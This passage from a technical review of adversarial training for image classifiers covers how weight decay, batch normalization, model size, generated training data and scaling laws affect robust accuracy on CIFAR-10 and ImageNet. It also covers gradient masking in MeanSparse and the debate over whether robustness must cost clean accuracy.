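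| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 30.87 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32 | 58.04 | 35.31 |

The two special batches contribute less to robustness at 16/255 than their purpose suggests. A ResNet-18 trained without them, but with the same rising budget, had 32.01% accuracy under Square Attack at 16/255, slightly more than the 31.16% with full OA-AT. The batches mainly raise clean accuracy, by three points, and also raise robust accuracy at 8/255 by about one point.

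An earlier method for large budgets trains at 8/255 and then fine-tunes at 16/255 for five epochs. In the same study, with settings chosen to keep clean accuracy near 80%, fine-tuned PGD-AT had 17.81% accuracy under the GAMA attack at 16/255, compared with 18.18% for ordinary PGD-AT.

### When a small budget is the better choice

A small budget makes sense when the expected attacks are small or the images have low contrast. It can also be better when the main concern is not an attacker.

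Sridhar and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 series on CIFAR-10-C, which applies common corruptions such as noise and blur to the test images. Average accuracy was 66.0% for the ordinary network and 81.97% for the one trained at 2/255. It then fell to 80.19% at 4/255, 75.46% at 8/255 and 69.37% at 12/255. WideResNet-28-10 also did best at 2/255, with 84.0%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first one or two brightness steps, and larger budgets reduce it.

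Medical images show a similar benefit at a higher price. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained a WideResNet-16-8 with TRADES at 4/255 on five small medical datasets, including tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST). They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. These are the two datasets with the largest differences:

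| Dataset | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 |
| PathMNIST | 4/255 | 76.08 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST | ordinary | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| OctMNIST | 4/255 | 72.60 | 60.90 |

Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks had between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy on the five datasets, and the ordinary ones had practically none. Mouton and colleagues then repeated the training at 8/255. Clean accuracy was slightly lower on every dataset, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They made this comparison on clean test images only, so it doesn't measure how much robustness the larger budget adds. A clinic whose images all come from the same scanner as the training data might reasonably prefer the ordinary network. Where scanners and image quality vary, 4/255 looks like the safer starting point, although Mouton and colleagues did not test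 whether training ordinary networks with corrupted images would make up part of the difference.

Smaller budgets may also help networks recognize unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well 21 detection methods could tell ImageNet photographs from images of other things, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Among networks less accurate than the ordinarily trained one, most of them adversarially trained, detection improved with clean accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). A smaller training budget preserves more clean accuracy, so it should help detection, but the study didn't isolate the budget's effect.

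In transfer learning, a network trained on a large dataset becomes the starting point for a different task. Salman and colleagues, who released the ImageNet ResNet-50 series in 2020, found that adversarially trained networks often transferred better than ordinary ones despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. The best budget depended on the new task, so several networks from the low end of the series are worth trying before one trained at 8/255, which loses 21 points of ImageNet accuracy.

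## Weight decay, batch normalization and other implementation choices

Early stopping explains only part of the improvement in PGD-AT between 2017 and 2020. Pang and colleagues noticed that Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT networks were more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping, although both groups used the same objective and perturbation budget. When Pang and colleagues examined the published code of these and other methods, they found large differences in settings that papers barely mention. The table compares the TRADES code with Rice and colleagues' code.

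| Setting | TRADES | Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Start of the attack | Gaussian noise | uniform noise |
| Batch normalization during the attack | evaluation mode | training mode |

Pang and colleagues found that implementation differences like these changed robust accuracy by about five percentage points, more than most gaps between objectives under a shared protocol. They did not test the attack's starting point separately, but it probably matters little with ten attack steps.

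### How weight decay works

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the training loss. The update then becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the original loss and η is the learning rate. Each update therefore shrinks every weight slightly before applying the gradient. With η = 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, an epoch of 391 updates would shrink the weights by about 18% at λ = 0.0005 and 8% at λ = 0.0002 if the gradient did nothing to oppose it.

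Pang and colleagues surveyed 21 methods, of which nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. They trained WideResNet-34-10 with PGD-AT at all three values, keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

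Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 4.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD-10 and 3.5 under AutoAttack, so weight decay alone accounts for most of the five-point discrepancy. Clean accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points across the table.

### Why robust accuracy is more sensitive

Weight decay must improve robustness by changing which solution training reaches, because shrinking the weights alone doesn't make a classifier more robust. Halving every weight of a linear classifier halves its margins, but it also halves the attacker's effect on them, so the attack succeeds on the same images.

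Pang and colleagues plotted slices of the space around test images and found that a weight decay of 0.0005 left more room between the images and the decision boundary. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an image is on, while robust accuracy also depends on the distance. If the boundary is 6/255 from an image at a low weight decay and 10/255 at a higher one, both networks classify the clean image correctly, but only the second withstands every attack at 8/255. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 barely changes the clean error but cuts the boundary error, as defined in the TRADES paper, from 39.4 to 33.9 points.

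Overfitting also explains part of the gap. Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner, and robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy. Overfitting can't explain the whole gap, because the gap remained when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting set in.

Too much weight decay is also harmful, because it stops the network from fitting the training images. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested five values with PGD-AT on its own architecture, DS-Net. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 48.28% at 0.0003 to 54.14% at 0.0005, then fell to 49.69% at 0.0007. Clean accuracy varied by 2.9 points, more than in Pang and colleagues' results.

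Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argued in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that weight decay was better than adversarial training because it worked in a broader range of conditions, whereas adversarial training tended to worsen a network's other vulnerabilities. They also suggested combining the two, as all 21 methods in Pang and colleagues' survey do.

### Batch normalization during the attack

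Batch normalization rescales each channel inside the network to

γ·(z − μ)/σ + b,

where z is the channel's value, μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation, and training learns γ and b. In training mode, μ and σ come from the current batch, and each forward pass also updates a stored running average of them. In evaluation mode, the layer uses the stored averages and leaves them unchanged. A finished network normally runs in evaluation mode, since its answer for one image would otherwise depend on the other images in the batch.

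In PGD-AT, running the attack in training mode updates batch normalization's stored averages at every attack step, using images that are only partly perturbed. In a common setting, each pass moves the averages a tenth of the way towards the current batch's statistics. With ten attack steps and one pass for the weight update, only about 15% of the stored averages then comes from the finished adversarial examples. If the attack runs in evaluation mode instead, the averages come entirely from those examples.

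Pang and colleagues compared batch normalization's training and evaluation modes for computing the attack on six architectures. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy on all of them, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. They recommend evaluation mode because it keeps partly perturbed images out of the averages. This doesn't explain the gain in clean accuracy, since partly perturbed images are closer to clean ones than finished adversarial examples are. The gain may instead occur because an attack computed with the stored averages is slightly weaker against the network used in the weight update, which would make training a little milder.

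Batch normalization causes a further problem for objectives that train on both clean and attacked images, such as TRADES. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that the two kinds of image produce clearly different averages, so a single set of averages fits neither well. One remedy is to give each kind its own normalization layers. But *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that this requires choosing between the layers at test time, when the clean layers lower robustness and the adversarial layers lower clean accuracy. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, avoid the choice by using separate layers only during training and running every test image through the adversarial ones.

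*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) found that switching batch normalization from stored averages to batch statistics at test time raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean images. A test that accidentally leaves the network in training mode can therefore give misleading results.

### One setting at a time

The next table shows how other changes affected the same WideResNet-34-10. The standard run used a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and ReLU units, with batch normalization in training mode during the attack. Pang and colleagues evaluated the changes in batch size only against PGD-10.

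| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Evaluation mode during the attack | 87.38 | 56.04 | 51.93 |
| Batch size 512 | 86.29 | 50.17 | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.47 | 55.49 | – |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 86.60 | 56.44 | 52.70 |
| Adam instead of SGD | 81.00 | 52.54 | 46.52 |

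Quadrupling the batch size without changing the learning rate lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 6.4 points but did not reduce clean accuracy, as with low weight decay. The two may share a cause. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, and weight decay shrinks the weights by the same proportion at each update, so a batch size of 512 cuts the total shrinkage to about a quarter. Multiplying the learning rate by four restores the shrinkage, and doing so recovered most of the lost robustness. It also restores the total size of the gradient steps, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

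Label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.4 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points on the two networks tested. However, smoothing can cause gradient masking, and there is a slight sign of this at 0.4. On ResNet-18, that amount of smoothing raised accuracy under 1,000-step PGD by 0.7 points when the attack used cross-entropy, but lowered it by 0.1 points when the attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss.

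Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU without the kink at zero. With TRADES, replacing ReLU with softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 points on the smaller ResNet-18 but by only 0.1 on the larger WideResNet-34-10. Of seven alternatives to ReLU tested on ResNet-18, only softplus improved accuracy under PGD-10. Four of the others were trained with a much lower weight decay because they performed far worse at 0.0005, so their results don't isolate the effect of the activation function.

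Three other variants of SGD scored within about half a point of the standard one. Adam and AdamW scored four to six points lower than SGD on both networks, although each was tested with only one initial learning rate. DS-Net's results also favor SGD, which scored 54.14% under PGD-20, while four other optimizers scored between 37% and 41%.

Pang and colleagues also tested two changes to the training attack. Raising the perturbation budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most half a point. Stopping the attack early, as in friendly adversarial training, raised clean accuracy by two to four points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about two to three.

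Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy on the WideResNet by 0.5 points and label smoothing of 0.1 raised it by 0.55, but together they raised it by only 0.8. For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend a baseline of batch size 128, SGD with momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005 and evaluation mode during the attack. They consider label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function optional.

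### Adaptive weight decay

With a fixed λ, the balance between the loss gradient and the weight decay shifts during training. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, keep it constant by recalculating λ at every update:

λ_t = λ_awd · ‖g‖/‖θ‖.

λ_awd is a constant the researcher chooses, and a moving average smooths λ_t. If λ_awd is 0.022 and the weights have a norm of 35, a gradient with a norm of 1 gives a weight decay of 0.0006, and a gradient with a norm of 0.1 gives 0.00006. The method adds almost no computation because training already computes the gradient.

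Ghiasi and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 (ResNet-18 for SVHN) with seven-step PGD-AT at 8/255 for 200 epochs, using a cosine learning-rate schedule starting at 0.1. They held out a tenth of the training images to choose the checkpoint, and compared the best of 17 fixed weight-decay values with the best of nine adaptive weight-decay settings.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive |
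|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 | 87.08 | 45.19 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 | 61.39 | 22.53 | 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87 | 48.46 | 16.73 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 92.04 | 93.04 | 44.16 | 47.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive network's weights had a norm of 7.1, against 35.6 for the fixed one. Gains in both clean and robust accuracy are unusual, but their size depends on how long the baseline trains. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, the adaptive method led by 1.5 points after 50 epochs (49.5% against 48.0%) and by more than four after 100, 200 or 300. The fixed method did best after 50 epochs and the adaptive method after 100, when it reached 51.2%, so the lead is 3.2 points if each trains for its best length.

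The gain also shrank to half a point at a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting tends to be milder. This suggests adaptive weight decay mainly protects against overfitting. Pang and colleagues' plain PGD-AT reached 52.19% with a fixed weight decay, although they used a deeper network and a stepwise schedule.

Another CIFAR-100 experiment shows how much tuning the baseline can matter. Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, an optimizer designed to find flat minima. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.55% with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005 and 29.54% with the adaptive method. They searched again for the best fixed value and found 0.00281, which gave 26.38% and closed more than half of the gap.

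### When settings reverse a ranking

Weight decay can also change which objective looks better. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES as well as PGD-AT on WideResNet-34-10. These are the AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255, with training mode during the attack:

| Weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

TRADES leads PGD-AT by 2.2 points when both use the lower weight decay and by 1.6 when both use the higher one. If only TRADES used the higher value, it would lead by 5.1 points, and if only PGD-AT used it, PGD-AT would lead by 1.25. Copying baselines from earlier publications can introduce either mismatch, even in a paper that never mentions weight decay.

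Random variation is much smaller. In two examples from Croce and colleagues, repeating AutoAttack on the same network with four seeds gave standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 points. Retraining adds more variation, with a standard deviation of up to 0.24 points across Pang and colleagues' five TRADES runs. If two methods both vary by that much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.34 points, so a lead below about 0.7 points could easily be chance. Less stable methods need a wider margin, especially single-step ones that sometimes collapse.

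Differences in settings can account for leads of three to five points. If researchers copy a baseline's result from an earlier paper, a new objective's lead over it therefore has to exceed that range to be good evidence that the objective helped. A smaller lead can be convincing if they retrained both methods with the same settings, tuned them equally and repeated the runs.

### Baselines in 2026

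Recent papers mostly use a weight decay of 0.0005, but their baselines still differ. The table lists PGD-AT results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its last two rows come from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which is also the source of the earlier comparison of single-step methods.

| Source | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 82.52 | 48.51 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 85.04 | 44.28 |
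| Pan and Yao | 85.35 | 44.33 |
| Pan and Yao, with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 |

All four networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, an initial or peak learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, yet their robust accuracies span 6.2 points. Pan and Yao's results varied little between runs, so the spread isn't due to chance. They say they trained every method with weight averaging, so the version with averaging is the fair baseline for their other methods.

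Gonçalves and colleagues match most of Pang and colleagues' recommendations, including the optimizer, but their description of the training setup omits the normalization mode and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Normalization mode had little effect on robustness in Pang and colleagues' tests, so the choice of checkpoint is more likely to explain the 4.2-point gap. Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 25 epochs after the first learning-rate drop, compared with 10 in Pang and colleagues' runs, and their network has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, which is consistent with overfitting.

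Gonçalves and colleagues' main result is that their add-on module raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT from 44.28% to 47.28% on ResNet-18 and from 48.18% to 51.62% on WideResNet-34-10. Both improved networks are still less robust than Pang and colleagues' networks without the module, which reached 48.51% and 52.19%. The module did help under Gonçalves and colleagues' settings, where it and its competitors started from the same baseline. But if part of its benefit comes from reducing overfitting, the gain would be smaller on a baseline that already avoids overfitting. Measuring that would require adding the module to a network trained with Pang and colleagues' settings.

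## Model size, extra data and the cost in clean accuracy

Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% robust accuracy at 8/255 with PGD-AT on a WideResNet-34-10, training only on CIFAR-10's own images. The most robust network on RobustBench reaches 73.71%. Larger networks account for part of the difference, but additional training images account for more. Those images also raised clean accuracy, which is relevant to an older dispute about whether robust networks must be less accurate on clean images.

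### Size, activation functions and unlabelled images

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks to measure how much each factor contributes to robustness. Their baseline was a WideResNet-28-10 trained with PGD-AT and early stopping, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional images from 80 Million Tiny Images. An ordinary classifier selected the images that most resembled CIFAR-10 classes and labeled them. The table gives the baseline's robust accuracy in percent and the gain in points from each change, under attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

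| Training | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 more images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| TRADES instead of PGD-AT | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |

The extra images add 7.6 points of robust accuracy, over five times as much as any other change in the table. They also raise clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth alternative to ReLU. Other smooth activations did not help reliably, so the small gains that Pang and colleagues found with softplus may not carry over to other training setups.

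Making a network deeper can help more than making it wider. A WideResNet-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust than a WideResNet-28-20 on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points more robust with the additional images, although both took about five hours to train.

The choice of additional images matters as well as their number. Using a different classifier to pick the 500,000 images raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.12%. With only the 200,000 highest-scoring of these, it was 57.29%, and with a million it was 58.89%. The drop from 59.12% to 58.89% is no larger than the standard deviation between repeated baseline runs, so it's safer to say that the benefit levelled off. Gowal and colleagues conclude instead that a million is too many, because images further down the ranking are less relevant.

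They then combined TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU. With the additional images, a WideResNet-28-10 (36 million parameters) reached 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) reached 65.88%. Without them, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.20%, only 0.34 points more than a WideResNet-34-20 (186 million). So making an already large network larger helped little when it was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

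### Generated images

An image generator trained on CIFAR-10's training images can supply as many new, relevant pictures as the researcher wants, without a search. The next table shows the effect on robust accuracy at 8/255, using the April 2026 version of RobustBench. Its newest networks date from 2024, and *VanillaBench* confirms that this was still true in July 2026. Each robust accuracy is the lowest figure from any evaluation.

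| Network | Generated images | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 2021 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 2021 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2023 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 2021 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
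| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 2024 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two networks trained with a million images come from the same paper, so they give a fair measure of the effect of size. The larger one has 3.5 points more robust accuracy and 1.2 points more clean accuracy. Comparisons between years are rougher because other training settings changed too. The 2023 WideResNet-28-10 used a fifth as many images as the 2021 network, but from a better generator, and has 3.9 points more robust accuracy and 4.9 points more clean accuracy.

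Extra data can also make up for a smaller model. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images has 58.50% robust accuracy, more than the far larger WideResNet-70-16 trained without generated images.

### The scaling laws behind 73.71%

The last two rows of the table come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to predict how robustness depends on the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of those images. They measured quality by FID, a standard distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two have the same statistics. Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

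L = A/N^a + B·(1 + FID)^c / D^b + E·(1 + FID)^e.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and the third remains no matter how large both become. Lower-quality images increase the third term and also change how much each additional image helps.

To fit the formula, the researchers trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image only about once. They fitted A, B, E, a and b to 40 runs on their best images, then c and e to runs on three other sets. The formula predicted the loss well on two sets they had left out of the fit.

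Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. One update with TRADES and a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update. For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the lowest loss when the network and dataset grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large.

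By this standard, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters (79 million) and was 0.9 points more robust. For the record run they used more computation, training a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples from about 300 million distinct generated images. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The real images aren't essential, since another network trained only on generated ones reached 71.7%.

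#### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited computation and perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

This prediction is much less certain than the advice on network size. The largest runs used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so 10^30 is an extrapolation by a factor of four billion. The ceiling also depends on the form of the equation. For one set of images, the researchers' simpler power law, which has no floor on the loss, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations. Their two formulas with a floor put the lowest possible loss on those images at 0.55 and 0.56. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so it isn't yet clear whether there is a ceiling.

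#### The comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues also used human performance to look for a ceiling on robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions of those images. If all of them can recognize the other 7,371 attacked images, the people's average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

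The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

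The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence. Three people from one team are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people, so a different network would have produced different images. The share of invalid images could also grow as networks improve, since attacks on robust networks tend to add features of other classes. The evidence is stronger that 8/255 is large enough to make some CIFAR-10 images invalid, as Addepalli and colleagues' examples suggested for 16/255.

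### Why MeanSparse lost its lead

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reported 75.28% for a modified version of the same WideResNet-94-16. Their method needs no further training. It inserts an operator before each activation function that replaces any value z close to its channel's average μ with the average itself:

output = μ if |z − μ| ≤ ασ, and z otherwise,

where σ is the channel's standard deviation on the training images and α sets the width of the band. If μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.25, the operator changes 0.53 to 0.5 and leaves 0.6 alone. Their reasoning is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. Clean accuracy hardly changes, which supports the first half of this.

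Inside the band the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. A gradient attack therefore gets no information about how to push a value out of the band, even when doing so would fool the network. This is gradient masking. The remedy is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for such cases. It keeps the operator when computing the network's output but replaces it with something smooth, such as the identity function, when computing the gradient. RobustBench lists the following results for Auto-PGD with BPDA:

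| Network | Original, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

Under the better attack, both modified networks are less robust than the originals, so the reported gains came from masking.

Amini and colleagues had acknowledged the masking and tested for it in two ways. They first ran the gradient-free Square Attack, under which a ResNet-18's accuracy still rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with the operator. This was a weak test because gradient attacks had already reduced the unmodified network's accuracy to 49.12%. They also designed an attack that avoids changes the operator would block, but it lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points more than ordinary PGD. It steered the search away from blocked features but did not replace the zero gradients. RobustBench's automatic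 warning, which relies on Square Attack, did not flag the problem either.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

The highest AutoAttack result on ImageNet at 4/255 is 62.12%, for a Swin-L (a large vision transformer) with MeanSparse. Without MeanSparse, the same model has 59.56% robust accuracy and 78.92% clean accuracy. AutoAttack overstated MeanSparse's robustness by two to three points on CIFAR-10, about as much as the claimed gain here, so 59.56% is the safer figure for the state of the art. For the same reason, the 42.67% from a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean accuracy is a better figure to use for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 than the 44.78% reported with MeanSparse.

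The ImageNet figure is nearly twice the 31.08% that free adversarial training reached under PGD in *Fast is better than free*. Extra data seems to explain little of this progress, since *VanillaBench* reports that only one of 30 robust ImageNet networks used any. Architecture probably explains more. In Amini and colleagues' tests with cross-entropy Auto-PGD, the recent convolutional design ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained, had 60.28% robust accuracy, compared with 52.24% for a RaWideResNet.

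### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Robust networks have always been less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Researchers make different assumptions about images, so they disagree about whether this gap is unavoidable or caused by too little data.

#### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label of −1 or 1. One feature matches the label with probability p and is too large for the attacker to reverse. Each of the many other features is weakly related to the label, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

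Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. Their average is 0.03 or −0.03, give or take 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. More generally, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker, which is 19% when clean accuracy is 99%.

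More training data can't remove this trade-off, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. Perturbations of 8/255 rarely have this effect on photographs, since at least nine tenths of the CIFAR-10 test images remained recognizable in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

The joint rise in clean and robust accuracy is consistent with the theorem but restricts what it can explain. If the networks of 2019 had already reached the limit the theorem describes, more images could not have improved both accuracies at once. If image data has such a limit, it must lie at higher accuracies than those networks reached.

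#### Well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images have no such limit at the usual budgets. They observed that images of different classes in common datasets are more than 2ε apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images. Perturbing an image by up to ε leaves it within ε of the original but more than ε from every image of another class, so its label stays correct.

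The argument shows that a suitable classifier exists for a given collection of images, but not that a network can learn one from the training images that also works on new ones. The distance between the photographs in a dataset also doesn't determine the distance between classes. Bartoldson and colleagues found about 280 test images that an attack at 8/255 had turned into convincing pictures of another class. CIFAR-10 may have no photograph of that class near the original image, but there is evidently a nearby picture that people assign to it.

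#### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offered an explanation that fits the rise in both accuracies more directly. They showed that training on perturbed examples can increase clean error when data is limited, even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and perturbations never change the true label.

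Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights, where the output is exactly w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines w₃ but not w₁ or w₂. The training method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets w₁ and w₂ to zero. Adding a correctly labelled second input, (1, 1, 0), determines the sum of w₁ and w₂, and the smallest weights that fit divide that sum equally.

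Suppose the true values are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Without the second example, the model is off by 1 on w₁ and 0 on w₂. Adding the example makes it off by 0.5 on both. If test inputs have ten times as much variance along x₂ as along x₁, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The second example is correct, but the two examples don't determine both weights, and the fitted weights predict worse than before. Enough varied examples would determine both weights and remove the extra error.

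Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more labelled images. They also tested robust self-training (RST), which adds training images labelled by an ordinary network. They proved that, for a noise-free linear model with unlimited unlabelled data, a version of RST never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. The table shows their results, in percent, for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images.

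| Training | Clean | Clean, more images | PGD-20 | PGD-20, more images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 91.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

The additional images helped ordinary training too, so the fair comparison is within each column. The gap between ordinary training and PGD-AT shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points, and the gap for TRADES from 11.2 to 6.7. The PGD-AT results without additional images are identical to those in Mądry and colleagues' paper, so differences in training settings may account for part of the improvement. Gowal and colleagues' baseline gained 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 7.6 of robust accuracy with the objective unchanged, which is better evidence that data alone can raise both.

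This account assumes that perturbations never change the label, which is a weak assumption at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images suggest that it fails for about 7% of the test set. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a parallel analysis by Min and colleagues (2020), which found that the trade-off disappears with unlimited data when perturbations are small but persists when they are large enough to change the true label.

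Any loss of clean accuracy from invalid images would come from training, which keeps the original label for these images. A network may therefore have to ignore features that it needs to recognize the other class. The images don't force clean accuracy down by themselves, because a network could classify every clean image correctly and still fail on the 7% that an attack can make invalid.

### The gap that remains

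*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the robust networks' average shortfall in points against the best ordinary network, against one with the same or a similar architecture, and against exact architecture matches only.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Best ordinary | Same or similar | Exact match |
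|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

For the 41 exact matches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the shortfall ranges from 2.2 to 15.8 points. A figure caption in the same paper gives a range of 4.8 to 7.8 points, but the paper's detailed results contradict it. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so its larger shortfall is expected under Raghunathan and colleagues' account. It could also reflect a harder task.

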